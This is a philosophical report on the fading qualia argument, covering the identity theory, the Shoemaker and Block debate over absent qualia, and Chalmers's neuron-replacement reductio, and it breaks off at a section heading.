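# Accepting Fading Qualia: Can Experience Dim While Judgment and Behavior Stay the Same?

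## Background on the identity theory and silicon neurons

In the philosophy of mind, "fading qualia" refers to an imagined case in which someone's neurons are replaced, one at a time, with silicon parts that do the same job. The person's experience slowly dims, but they go on acting, talking and thinking about it exactly as before. Philosophers use the case to ask whether conscious experience depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts work together. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) found the case too implausible to accept and concluded that experience depends only on how the parts work together. That conclusion is awkward for anyone who thinks an experience is identical to a biological state of the brain, because on that view the silicon should make a difference at some point, whatever the person says.

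### Experience, judgment and organization

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how bright red looks or how a headache feels. Ned Block (2009), in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, describes this aspect of the mind with Thomas Nagel's phrase "what it is like" to have an experience. Some philosophers use "qualia" only for nonphysical properties. The argument about fading requires only the neutral sense, in which a headache has a felt quality whether or not that quality is physical.

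A phenomenal judgment is a judgment about one's own current experience, such as "I see bright red", said of how things look, or "my head is throbbing". It differs from a judgment about the world. Someone who looks at a white shirt under a red lamp may wrongly judge that the shirt is red while correctly judging that it looks red. A phenomenal judgment also differs from the experience itself, as judging that one's head is throbbing is distinct from the throbbing. The dispute over fading qualia is mostly about whether a healthy, attentive person's phenomenal judgments can fail to match their experience.

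"How the parts work together" needs a stricter definition, and Chalmers supplies one. A system's functional organization is the pattern of causal interaction among its parts, and between those parts and whatever goes in and comes out. To specify one, you list

1. a number of components;
2. for each component, the different states it can be in;
3. the dependencies, that is, how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states of the components.

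Suppose a system has two components, A and B, each either on or off. A comes on when someone presses a button, B comes on a moment after A, and a bell rings a moment after B. This description doesn't specify what A and B are made of, so two electrical relays can have this organization, and so can two people with flags, provided each reacts to the right thing at the right time.

A brain has many organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. Dividing it into two hemispheres is far too coarse to capture a mind. Chalmers therefore asks for a level of detail fine enough to fix everything the system is able and disposed to do, and he thinks the level of single neurons probably suffices. If glial cells, which support the neurons, turn out to contribute, they count as components too. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at this level and are in corresponding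 states at the time. Without the requirement of corresponding states, a sleeping twin might count as an isomorph of a waking one. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same experiences.

Silicon neurons are used in thought experiments to build isomorphs in small steps. In Chalmers's version, a chip replaces a neuron. Transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and other parts convert the result back into electrical and chemical output. Once two neighboring neurons have been replaced, their chips can exchange digital signals directly, so as the silicon region grows, biochemical mechanisms remain only along its edge. Engineers have built simpler versions of this chip. *Duplicating the Brain*, a paper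 on brain-like hardware, traces them to 1991, when Mahowald and Douglas presented an analog circuit with some of the functional characteristics of a biological neuron, whereas the thought experiment requires all the characteristics that affect what the person does.

### The identity theory

The modern identity theory begins with U. T. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), which proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain. Many philosophers of the time thought they could refute this by reasoning alone. They argued that people can describe their sensations while knowing nothing about brains, that people check claims about sensations and claims about brains in different ways, and that there is no contradiction in saying that a man is in pain though nothing is going on in his brain. Place accepted these points but denied that they counted against his proposal. He suspected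 that the objectors had confused two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, whereas "His table is an old packing case" is true because of what the table happens to be made of, which one finds out by looking. Place thought the claim about consciousness was of the second kind, like "Lightning is a motion of electric charges", and so was a scientific hypothesis that might be false.

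Correlation alone would not establish an identity hypothesis. The tides follow the moon, but nobody concludes that they are the same thing. Place held that two sets of observations are of the same event when the scientific account directly explains what ordinary observers report. For example, an electrical discharge in the air produces the visual stimulation that leads people to report a flash of lightning. To apply this test to consciousness, we would need to find the brain processes that explain what people report when they introspect.

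J. J. C. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, made the claim stricter by arguing that sensations are identical with brain processes in the sense in which 7 is identical with the smallest prime greater than 5. His main reason was simplicity. If sensations were merely correlated with brain processes, basic laws would have to tie each sensation to a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons, and no known law of nature has that form. Smart also explained how people can report brain processes without knowing it. Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying, roughly, that something is going on that is like what goes on when they really see an orange in good light. Smart called such a report "topic-neutral" because it doesn't specify what that something is.

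Smart admitted that he could not say which brain processes are experiences. Fifty years later Block, who traces the modern form of his biological view to Place and Smart, offered an example. The visual experience of a certain kind of motion might be a brain state that includes a particular sort of activity in area MT+, a region of the visual cortex where damage can destroy the capacity for that experience. Block does not think the activity would be enough by itself, and he expects later science to replace the example. He also thinks it foolish to assume that the brain's chemistry plays no part in experience. Information in the brain passes from an electrical code to a chemical one and back, and for all anyone knows this conversion is part of what experience physically is.

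A "token" identity theory identifies a particular experience, such as the headache someone has now, with a particular brain event. A "type" identity theory identifies kinds of experience with kinds of brain state, so the relation between them has to be one to one, as Hill (2019) observes in *Mind, identity theory of*. Only the type theory raises a problem about silicon neurons, so "identity theory" means the type theory from here on.

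The identity theory's main rival is functionalism, which holds that a state counts as pain because of the role it plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified version, in which pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to cause distress, wincing and a desire to be rid of it. A nerve process may play that role in us, and a silicon state may play it in a Martian. A functionalist would say that both we and the Martian are in pain, whereas an identity theorist would say that pain is the nerve process.

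### From type identity to lost experience

In the literature, Dave is an ordinary biological subject, Robot is his functional isomorph, made entirely of silicon, and Joe is in between, with half his neurons replaced. If Dave has a throbbing headache, an identity theorist will deny that Robot has one.

1. Throbbing headaches of Dave's kind are a type of neural process. Call it N.
2. If the headache just is N, nothing has the headache without having N.
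3. Robot has no neurons, so nothing in Robot is an instance of N.
4. Robot does not have the headache.
5. Robot is Dave's functional isomorph by stipulation, so it groans, asks for an aspirin and complains of the throbbing exactly as Dave does.

This leaves open the possibility that Robot's silicon process is an experience of a type no human has ever had. Place's original thesis rules that out because it covers all states of consciousness. If every one of them is a brain process, a system without a brain has none.

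On the identity theory, Dave has a headache and Robot does not. Across the cases between them, the headache may dim gradually, or it may vanish all at once with one small replacement, which is called suddenly disappearing qualia. Most writers find sudden disappearance harder to believe, so the identity theorist is left with dimming. Because every replacement preserves the organization, Joe, an intermediate case, complains as loudly as Dave even though his pain is weaker.

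Stipulating that a person's behavior and causal structure stay the same guarantees that their judgments do too only if judging is a matter of function. Place thought that it was, or nearly. He took knowing, believing and wanting to be dispositions to behave, and treated sensations, mental images and the like as inner processes. Together, these views have the awkward result that replacing a person's neurons with silicon preserves their beliefs but removes their sensations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, another identity theorist, David Armstrong, identified beliefs with brain states as well, and Smart came to agree, though Place resisted.

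The weak point in the derivation is step 3, which depends on how narrowly one defines the type N. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* describes two ways in which defenders have loosened it. One is to restrict each identity to a species or a structure, so that human pain is one kind of process and Martian pain another. The other is to let the physical kind be a disjunction, "this neural process or that silicon one". Either would let Robot keep some kind of headache, but an identity theorist who adds a new disjunct for every material that can play the role has conceded most of the dispute to the functionalist. Only a theorist who refuses to loosen the type is pushed toward lost experience. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, compares such a view to the claim that water is the liquid phase of H2O, so that some other clear, drinkable liquid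 would not be water. On this view, consciousness is a certain functional organization of neural tissue, and the same organization in another material would not be consciousness.

The comparison also helps with a difficulty in Place's explanatory test. In Robot, a silicon process accounts for the reports just as well as N accounts for Dave's, so by that test the silicon process seems to have an equal claim to be the headache. The identity theorist can answer that we use the test to find out what headaches are in the creatures we started with. Chemists discovered that water is H2O by asking what fills rivers and quenches thirst, but if another liquid did the same on a distant planet, many philosophers would still deny that it was water. Whether pain is like water in this respect is part of the dispute.

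### What the laws of nature allow

Philosophers use "possible" in several senses, and the argument about fading concerns only one of them. A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is metaphysically possible if things could really have been that way, given what they are. Water without hydrogen is logically possible, but if water is H2O, it is arguably metaphysically impossible. A situation is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature permit it. A signal that travels faster than light is logically possible, but relativity rules it out.

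Chalmers grants that fading qualia may well be logically possible, but he claims that the laws connecting experience with the physical world rule them out. He remarks that being able to conceive of a world without relativity is no evidence against Einstein's theory. Organizational invariance is therefore a weaker thesis than functionalism. Some dualists could accept it, because one can hold that the right organization is always accompanied by experience, as a matter of natural law, and still deny that experience is nothing more than organization.

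Place and Smart both took the identity they proposed to be contingent, something that might have been false. Smart could imagine himself turned to stone and still having aches and pains, just as he could imagine that lightning was not electrical. Saul Kripke later argued that an identity such as that of heat with molecular motion holds in every possible world if it holds at all. If the same is true of pain and N, a silicon headache is metaphysically impossible, whereas if Smart was right, it merely does not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts that the early theorists held that their identities, though contingent, hold by natural law, and that Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1967 that the theory therefore covers every physically possible creature that can feel pain. This is enough for the theory to conflict with organizational invariance, so nothing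 about Joe depends on whether Smart or Kripke was right.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, and Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubt that a silicon part could match a neuron's function, because that function includes fine timing, the movement of ions and much chemical signaling as well as electrical spikes. Organizational invariance concerns only systems that do match, as Cao and Mogensen both note, so this report assumes a match from here on.

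Joe has a faint ache but sincerely complains of a throbbing head. The founders of the identity theory never held that such complaints are infallible. Smart explained the authority of first-person reports as a rule of language that normally "what Smith says goes", because we have nothing else to go by until the brain-process theory is far better developed. On Block's biological account, the machinery of consciousness has no necessary connection with the machinery of reporting, so a report could in principle be wrong even when the reporting machinery works properly. To accept fading, however, an identity theorist must allow for more than occasional error: Joe misjudges nearly everything he feels, even though he reasons as well as Dave does, and no amount of further reflection will correct him.

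## First disputes over experience lost without notice, 1975 to 1992

Joe still has some experience and misjudges it. Philosophers first argued about a more extreme case, a state that does everything pain does but has no felt quality. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor raised it in 1972, in *What Psychological States Are Not*, as an objection to functionalism. They argued that, for all anyone knows, the laws of nature allow two states to have the same connections to inputs, outputs and other states even though only one feels like anything. A functionalist would then have to say that someone who feels nothing is in pain. Philosophers call this the absent qualia objection.

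Block and Fodor raised the objection tentatively, in only a couple of pages. Sydney Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, thought it deserved a long answer because he often heard it in conversation but seldom saw it in print. He argued that the case is impossible because, if it were possible, we could not know our own experience.

### Shoemaker's argument from self-knowledge

Pain makes people wince, shield the injured part, and believe that something is wrong with their body. It also makes them believe that they feel a certain way. Shoemaker calls this second kind of belief a "qualitative belief", which is roughly what this report calls a phenomenal judgment. His argument starts from the fact that pain causes such beliefs.

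1. Pain tends to cause the belief that one is in a state with a certain felt quality.
2. Suppose a state without any felt quality could play the whole causal role of pain. It would then cause that belief too.
3. In that case, the presence or absence of felt quality makes no difference to what people believe about their experience, or to anything else that pain causes.
4. Nobody can know about a feature that makes no difference to what a state causes.
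5. So if such a state is possible, nobody can know that their own pains have a felt quality.
6. People do know this.
7. So such a state is impossible.

Step 4 relies on a causal theory of knowledge, on which we know about something only if it has effects that reach us. Shoemaker applied the theory to other people's pains as well as our own. If felt quality had no effects of its own, we could not infer it from a groan. He added that on a causal theory of reference we could not even name it, so people describing how coffee smells would be talking about something no one could ever know. He thought this absurd. He also denied relying on verificationism, the doctrine that a claim nobody can check is meaningless. He assumed only that if felt quality is essential to pain, it must be knowable in some of the ways pain is.

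Suppose a brain scan shows that a man who complains of pain lacks the neural state that always accompanies our own complaints. Shoemaker argued that this would not settle whether the man feels pain, because we would first need grounds for thinking that our own state has a felt quality, and our only grounds are behavior and introspection. The man has the same grounds, and they support his claim as well as they support ours. An identity theorist who thinks that pain is a neural state, as water is H2O, will reply that the scan shows the man has something other than pain. But this reply assumes that introspection is trustworthy in our own case, and Shoemaker argued that it could not be if the man's condition were possible.

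If the argument works, a state with pain's role and no felt quality is logically impossible. Chalmers later drew the weaker conclusion that the laws of nature rule such states out. But Shoemaker claimed less than Chalmers in another respect, because he allowed that two people with the same functional organization might see colors differently, so that red things look to one of them as green things look to the other.

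If such inversion is possible, as Shoemaker conceded, no causal role can define a belief about one specific quality, such as the belief that a tomato looks *this* way. Critics could then object that he could not count such beliefs as part of pain's functional role. He answered that pain also causes the more general belief that one is in a state with some felt quality or other. A functionalist can define this belief because it does not refer to any specific quality, and Shoemaker thought it was enough for his argument.

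The repaired argument, however, does not directly apply to Joe. When Joe believes that he is in a state with some felt quality, he is right, because he has a faint ache. His mistake is about how strong the ache is. Shoemaker's argument rules out a Robot that feels nothing, and so it rules out experience that fades to zero. Ruling out a subject who feels less than he thinks would require a further argument about beliefs concerning specific qualities, beliefs that Shoemaker had set aside.

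Shoemaker came closer to the topic of fading when he discussed color inversion within one person. In a note, he imagines a man named George and divides the spectrum into six bands, A to F. One day George reports that many things look very different to him, although he knows that their colors have not changed. It is as if bands A and F had swapped places and each had turned upside down. His behavior supports his report, because he now easily distinguishes some shades he used to confuse and confuses others he used to distinguish. He later reports the same sort of swap between B and E, and then between C and D. After the third change, George's judgments about which colors resemble each other agree with everyone else's again, yet he says that every color looks the way its opposite once did. Shoemaker thought we would have to accept the total inversion because there was evidence for each partial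 change.

George's story is believable because he notices each change. He says new things and sorts colors in new ways, so his functional organization changes at every stage. Shoemaker held that an inversion within one person that no one, including that person, could detect would be incoherent in much the same way as absent qualia. Someone could define "qualitative state" to permit this, but then qualitative states would no longer be what makes things look alike or different to people. Fading qualia would be an undetectable change of this kind, since neuron replacement keeps Joe's functional organization fixed and he has nothing to report.

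### Block's reply

In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) accepted that we know the felt quality of our pains and did not object to a reasonable causal theory of knowledge. He rejected the inference from step 2 to step 3. He used Larry Davis's phrase "ersatz pain" for a state that has the causal role of pain but no felt quality. If ersatz pain is possible, then something other than felt quality can produce the effects of pain, but it does not follow that felt quality has no effect when a person has real pain.

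Block's main analogy was a hydraulic computer, which calculates by moving fluid. An electrical device could be functionally identical and contain no fluid, but that would not make the fluid in the hydraulic machine idle. Similarly, some mousetraps work without springs, but a trap that has a spring still needs it. Block thought that Shoemaker was picturing qualia as something like the color of the wires inside a sealed computer. Red wires would work as well as green ones, so nobody outside could ever find out their color. Someone who believes that absent qualia are possible can reject this picture and compare qualia to the fluid instead.

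Block traced the mistake to an ambiguity in the claim that felt quality makes no difference to what pain causes.

- On the strong reading, pain itself could lose its felt quality and still have all the same effects.
- On the weak reading, there could be some other state, functionally identical to pain, that has the same effects without the felt quality.

Step 4 is plausible on the strong reading, because a feature that a state could lose without consequence does seem unknowable. But the possibility of ersatz pain supports only the weak reading. If we use the weak reading throughout, step 3 becomes trivial, and step 4 means that we cannot know about a feature of our own states if some other state could play the same role without it. Anyone who doubts Shoemaker's conclusion will also doubt this claim.

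Block also explained why a functionalist might overlook the ambiguity. If pain is just a causal role, any state with that role is pain, so the "other state" in the weak reading is also pain and the two readings are equivalent. Shoemaker could not use this argument to defend functionalism, because it assumes that functionalism is true.

To show what ersatz pain might be like, Block described a body that looks human from the outside but has a hollow head containing a little man, a bank of lights connected to the sense organs, and a console of buttons connected to the muscles. On the wall hangs an enormous table that lists the output and next state for each combination of current state and input. Block's small example of such a table describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. After one nickel, the machine gives nothing and enters a second state, in which another nickel produces a Coke.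 The little man reads the lights, looks up the entry, presses the buttons and writes the number of the new state on a blackboard. If the table describes you, and you have a bad headache, the body calls for aspirin just as you do. The little man has no headache, and Block asked why we should suppose that the whole system has one.

Block did not offer this as evidence that absent qualia are possible, because he thought intuitions about such cases were easy to manipulate. He also admitted that the system seems to lack thoughts as much as qualia. This matters for the later dispute because a system without thoughts has no false beliefs about its experience, so Block's hollow-headed body is not an example of someone who is wrong about what they feel.

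### What the reply gives the identity theorist

Block is right, at least, that an effect can have different causes in different cases without either cause being any less real. For example, two neighboring houses might have tap water at exactly the same temperature, though one heats it with a gas flame and the other with an electric element. The electric house proves that a house can have hot water without a flame, but the flame next door still heats the water there, which would run cold if someone put the flame out.

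The reply therefore frees the identity theorist from the serious charge of epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. On the identity theory, Dave's headache is the neural process N, and N causes his belief that his head is throbbing. N could not lose its felt quality and carry on as before, because having the headache just is having N. In Robot, a silicon process causes the corresponding belief, but that doesn't prevent Dave's headache from causing his.

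Whether Dave *knows* that he has a headache is harder to settle. He is like a tenant who cannot see the heater and can only turn on the tap. In a town where every house burns gas, hot water is a good sign of a flame. If half the town has gone electric, hot water is much weaker evidence, even if a flame still heats the water in his own house. So a belief can have the right cause and still fall short of knowledge. An identity theorist can reply that nobody has ever met a silicon person, and that merely possible heaters do not undermine what we learn from the tap. Some theories of knowledge support this reply and others do not. Shoemaker remarks at the start of his 1981 rejoinder, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, that the issues reach far beyond the success of one of his arguments. Later writers made the worry about knowledge more personal by asking whether our own experience might already have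 faded.

Suppose an engineer converts the gas house gradually, turning the flame down a little each day and the electric element up by the same amount, so that the water stays equally hot. Halfway through, the flame supplies half the heat, and a tenant who infers from the hot water that the flame is burning at full strength is mistaken. Joe is in a similar position. His weakened experience still helps cause his belief that his head is throbbing, and silicon supplies the rest of the cause. Block did not discuss this case, but his reply shows how Joe's error could arise without his experience being causally inert at any stage.

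The comparison fails because the tenant has no access to the flame except through the tap, whereas most people would say that Joe feels his headache rather than inferring it from its effects. Block's reply concerns what causes Joe's judgment. To make Joe believable, an identity theorist also has to explain how someone can have a faint ache, attend to it carefully and still judge it to be severe.

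### Replacing the brain a piece at a time

The replacement story entered the literature through a dispute about meaning rather than experience. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for a computer to understand language. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, yet understands no Chinese. Searle held that understanding requires the causal powers of a brain or something equivalent to them. The journal printed his article with commentaries, two of which used thought experiments about altering a brain bit by bit to find out which causal powers he meant.

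John Haugeland imagined a person whose neurons stay in place but stop responding to the chemical signals they send one another. A tiny, very fast demon watches every neuron and stimulates each one exactly when its neighbors would have. The person goes on talking normally, although every signal between neurons now depends on a demon that need not understand the conversation. Haugeland used the case to ask Searle why the ordinary chemical link should matter to understanding if the demon can replace it. Searle answered that the person would still understand, because the neurons kept their own causal powers and only had some help.

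Zenon Pylyshyn imagined integrated circuits gradually replacing your brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He argued that, on Searle's view, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now but would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Other people would hear words, but to you they would be only noises that the circuits made you produce. Pylyshyn found this consequence astonishing and took it to count against Searle. He also asked whether the material required for meaning was supposed to be groups of cells, single neurons, protein molecules or carbon atoms. He thought that whichever level Searle named, one could reproduce its function in some other material.

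An identity theorist has to answer that question too, since the type N needs a definition at some level. In other respects, Pylyshyn's subject is almost the reverse of Joe, who goes on making judgments while his experience fades. Pylyshyn's subject seems still to hear the noises but no longer means anything by them. Someone who means nothing by "my head is throbbing" has not said anything false, so if meaning disappears, there are no sincere false claims to explain.

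Searle had accepted that the person with Haugeland's demon understands, but denied that a system that merely simulates a brain's pattern of firing does. In *Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator* (1982), Steven Savitt connected the two cases with a series in which the demon takes over the work of the neurons as well as the links between them, until no working neurons remain. With this series, Savitt pressed Searle to explain where understanding stops and why.

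T. Cuda took up the gradual story in *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985) to argue that a person can lose their neurons without losing their mind. The chauvinism of the title is the view that only a system with neurons can have a mind. In Cuda's version, homunculi, tiny people like those in Block's hollow head, take over the tasks of a person's neurons step by step. Block had presented his homunculus-headed body already complete, which makes it easy to suppose that it has no mind. Someone who has watched a friend turn into such a system, with no change in conversation, will find that harder to believe.

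### The cases in the middle

Small steps alone do not prove much. A man can go bald one hair at a time, although no single hair makes the difference. In the same way, each replacement might remove a trace of experience too slight to matter by itself, and the last system might have none. A gradual series is a problem for the view that the mind vanishes at one particular step, but not for the view that it fades bit by bit, unless there is something wrong with the idea of a half-faded mind.

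Philosophers lacked an analysis of that halfway condition. Pylyshyn described a speaker who at first means what he says and later does not, but wrote little about the stages in between. Shoemaker and Block discussed states that have felt quality and states that have none. Shoemaker's George goes through intermediate stages, but he notices them all. Chalmers cites Pylyshyn, Savitt, Cuda and a version of the replacement scenario that Searle himself published in 1992. He calls the scenario "relatively familiar" but thinks it is important to analyze it correctly. He asks what the systems in between experience, if anything, and then compares the answer with what those systems say and judge about their own experience.

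## Chalmers's case against fading qualia, 1995 and 1996

Chalmers argues by reductio ad absurdum. He assumes the view he wants to refute, that Robot, Dave's silicon isomorph, has no experience at all, and derives something hard to believe from it. He first published the argument as an article in 1995. In 1996 he repeated most of it in *The Conscious Mind* and answered more objections.

Dave is at a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, the fans are shouting, the place smells of junk food, and Dave has a throbbing headache. Robot takes in the same sights and sounds and behaves as Dave does, but it feels nothing.

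1. Suppose that Dave has rich experience and that Robot, his functional isomorph, has none.
2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot. Each has one neuron fewer and one chip more than the system before it, and all have the same functional organization.
3. Experience is rich at one end of the series and absent at the other. So either it drops from rich to absent between two neighboring systems, or some systems in the middle have poorer experience than Dave.
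4. It does not drop from rich to absent between two neighbors.
5. So some system in the middle, Joe, is conscious but has much poorer experience than Dave.
6. Joe has Dave's organization and therefore makes Dave's judgments. They fit Dave's experience, so they are systematically wrong about Joe's.
7. Joe is rational and has no functional pathology, because his parts work together exactly as Dave's do.
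8. A conscious, rational subject with no functional pathology is not systematically wrong about its own experience.
9. Joe would be just such a subject, and wrong all the same. So the supposition is false, and Robot has experience.

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, reduces this argument to two premises. The first is that if absent qualia are possible, so are fading qualia. The second is that fading qualia are not possible. "Possible" again means permitted by the laws of nature. The first premise is true only if we have already ruled out a sudden drop in experience.

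Someone might accept both Dave and Robot and still deny that the mixed systems in step 2 could exist. For example, a chip next to a living neuron has to release the right chemicals, and it may not have room to store them. Chalmers replies that the argument only needs the system to work for a few seconds, so the chip would need only a few seconds' supply, and that we can imagine the whole system enlarged. He adds that gradual replacement must be feasible between at least some pairs of materials, and that it would be strange if organization fixed experience for those pairs and no others.

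### Why experience would not vanish at one step

Dave's experience might stay rich until a chip replaces the fifty-billionth neuron, and then vanish. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, since there is no apparent reason why that neuron should matter more than the one before it. A law of nature that linked brains to experience in this way would also contain a sudden jump, whereas in every fundamental law he knows of, a quantity that depends on a continuous quantity changes continuously with it.

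The obvious reply is that small causes often have large effects, as when a slight change in conditions tips a weather system into a storm. Chalmers answers in a note that such dependence is steep but still continuous. Suppose Dave's experience is almost fully vivid when 49.9 percent of his neurons are silicon and almost gone at 50.1 percent. In a brain of a hundred billion neurons, this seemingly sudden disappearance spans 200 million replacements. The subjects in between have faded experience, and one such subject is enough for the argument.

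The drop could be even steeper and occur within a single replacement. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a 2010 article, Chalmers (2014) responds by dividing the crucial component into ten or more parts and replacing them one at a time. Experience then either fades as the parts are replaced or vanishes when one of them is replaced, in which case we can divide that part too. In the end, either there is a subject with faded experience or replacing a few molecules eliminates experience entirely.

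The 1995 article also gives a more vivid argument, which the book omits. If one neuron made all the difference, someone could make an entire field of experience blink on and off by switching back and forth between the neuron and its chip. Mogensen doubts that this is so absurd. Some scientists think that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. Blinking experience may be odd, but nobody would notice the gaps, because during a gap there is no one there to notice.

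The appeal to smooth laws applies most directly to dualists, who believe that laws connect brain states with experiences distinct from them. Identity theorists recognize no such laws, because they hold that Dave's headache is the neural process N. They have to ask instead whether N itself can end abruptly. A process spread over billions of cells would more naturally dwindle as the cells disappeared, and an identity theorist who expects this must accept that someone like Joe is possible.

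### Joe at the basketball game

Joe exclaims about the vivid red and yellow uniforms, just as Dave does, but he does not experience bright red or yellow. Chalmers suggests that he might be experiencing tepid pink and murky brown, the faintest of reds and yellows, or colors darkened almost to black. Experience could probably also fade in ways we can't imagine. Joe complains about the noise, though he may experience it only as a distant rumble, and his headache is no more than a mild twinge.

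Experience could fade by losing intensity, with everything still there but weaker. It could lose distinctions, so that shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe. Or it could lose extent, with part of it missing. Chalmers's 1995 article describes the first two. His later text adds the third, with the example of someone whose visual experience has gone while their hearing remains. It also gives a starker example of lost distinctions, in which color experience shrinks to black and white.

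Some invented numbers make Joe's mistakes easier to compare. Suppose that chips replace neurons evenly throughout his brain, that we can score the vividness of a red experience from 0 to 100, and that sixteen fans are wearing scarves in sixteen shades of red.

| Neurons replaced | Vividness felt | Vividness judged | Shades felt | Shades judged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (Dave) | 100 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
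| A quarter | 75 | 100 | 9 | 16 |
| Half (Joe) | 50 | 100 | 4 | 16 |
| Three quarters | 25 | 100 | 1 | 16 |
| All (Robot) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 16 |

Joe's judgments stay the same at every stage because his organization does. His red has a vividness of 50, and he judges it to be 100. He also judges that no two scarves look alike. If the 16 scarves look to him like four groups of four, then 24 of the 120 possible pairs look the same to him, six in each group. He would still say that the scarves in those pairs look different, and he could even put all 16 in the right order, because his visual system still responds to small differences in the light.

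He is still right about the other 96 pairs. Chalmers's claim that Joe is wrong about everything he is experiencing is therefore too strong for distinctions, at least on these numbers. But this barely helps the identity theorist. By the time three quarters of the neurons are silicon, all the scarves look the same to the subject, and he is wrong about all 120 pairs. He is still conscious, with a vividness of 25, so Chalmers could run the argument with him instead of Joe.

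In an endnote, Chalmers considers whether Joe's concept of a red experience might refer to the pink experiences he now has when he looks at red things. Joe would then be right to say that he is having a red experience. Chalmers replies that this strategy would not help with distinctions. If two scarves look exactly alike to Joe, he is wrong to judge that they look different, whatever he means by "red". One could extend the idea to intensity and say that when Joe calls a color "very vivid", he is referring to a vividness of 50. But if Joe used to be Dave, he will still wrongly insist that the uniforms look as vivid as they did before the operation.

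Chalmers thinks Joe must lose some distinctions, because if all of them survived until they vanished together, that would be another sudden disappearance. This seems less certain than the corresponding claim about brightness. A photograph left in a sunny window keeps its contrasts, though they grow weaker, until the paper is almost blank. If experience faded like that, Joe would be wrong about how different the scarves look but might be right that they do look different. His errors would then be mostly errors of degree, which are easier to believe in, though they would still be large at half vividness.

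To picture a loss of extent, suppose the chips replace the neurons for vision first. Eventually Joe sees nothing, though he still hears the crowd as loudly as Dave does and has the full headache. He goes on praising the uniforms, so he is wrong about every color while still being right about sound and pain. His vision could not have gone in a single step either, because that would be a sudden disappearance on a smaller scale. So some earlier subject must have had a dim or incomplete visual field without being able to tell.

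### The premise about rational subjects

Step 8 gives the argument's first reason to think that the strange person described so far could not exist. It is the principle that a subject is not systematically wrong about its own experience, provided that it is conscious and rational and has no functional pathology.

The subject has to be conscious. Robot also claims to see bright red, but this doesn't trouble Chalmers much, because if Robot has no experience, there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong. He therefore needs Joe, who is conscious. The subject also has to be rational and unimpaired, which lets Chalmers set aside patients who deny their own blindness. And it needs the concepts to think about its experience, and most animals presumably lack these.

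The principle says that people are generally *capable* of accurate judgments, not that they are infallible. A fan caught up in the last minute of a close game may be unaware of a headache but notice it as soon as someone asks. Joe, however, will go on judging that his mild twinge is a severe throb no matter how long he attends to it. In Chalmers's words, he is "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience", and he can do nothing to change that. Chalmers argues that Joe cannot even privately know that the pain is mild while saying it is severe, because an unchanged organization leaves no room for new beliefs.

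Chalmers bases the principle on observation. In every case we are familiar with, he says, conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately if they are not distracted or irrational. He calls this one of the most salient empirical facts about consciousness. If Joe existed, his consciousness and cognition would be largely disconnected, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that consciousness works this way.

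In the book, Chalmers connects this with a broader argument about simplicity. Our own experience closely matches the information available to us for controlling what we do and say, and he proposes explaining the match with the simplest law that fits. A law that also required neurons would have an unnecessary extra condition. He compares it to a version of Newton's third law in which every action has an equal and opposite reaction unless the objects are made of gold.

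The observations alone do not establish that Joe would judge his experience accurately. Everyone whose judgments we have compared with their experience had both the organization of a brain and a brain made of neurons. The observations therefore fit "subjects organized like this judge accurately" and "subjects with brains like this judge accurately" equally well, but the two generalizations have different implications for Joe. We have to choose between them on grounds of simplicity. Identity theorists will say that simplicity favors their view because, as Smart argued, it needs no law to connect the brain with experience.

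The phrase "functional pathology" is also a problem. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because Joe is Dave's isomorph, so his processes work as well as Dave's. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this begs the question. The processes by which Joe judges his own experience produce false judgments every time, and on a natural reading that is a malfunction, even if it doesn't show up in his functional organization. Mogensen agrees that the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. But he thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case, and he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

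Cuda, in his 1985 article, had gone further than Chalmers. He claimed that it makes no sense to describe someone as so mistaken about their experience, because if it did, it would also make sense to think that we ourselves are mistaken in this way. Chalmers replies in another endnote that the suggestion makes sense but is false. He says he knows it is false in his own case because he has direct experience of bright red. Joe would write the same endnote, so although Chalmers can say that only one of them would be right, his reply will not much reassure a reader who worries about being Joe.

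### Falling asleep

Experience fades every night as people fall asleep. Chalmers mentions this case and also imagines moving back along the evolutionary chain from people to trilobites, which are extinct sea creatures. He accepts that experience gradually diminishes in both cases. But functioning diminishes too, unlike in Joe's case.

Someone who is nodding off in an armchair responds slowly, misses half of what people say, and does not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. If they come to believe this, they have probably started to dream and may well be having intense experiences. Dogs have poorer color experience than people and are also worse at telling colors apart. On the invented scale, the sleeper's judgment and alertness fall as their vividness drops to 50, whereas Joe's vividness drops to 50 while everything else about him stays at 100.

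So these cases do not refute the principle about rational subjects. They may support it a little, because experience and functioning change together in them. The support is weak because neural activity changes too, and an identity theorist would expect experience to change with it.

### Why the argument is not a sorites

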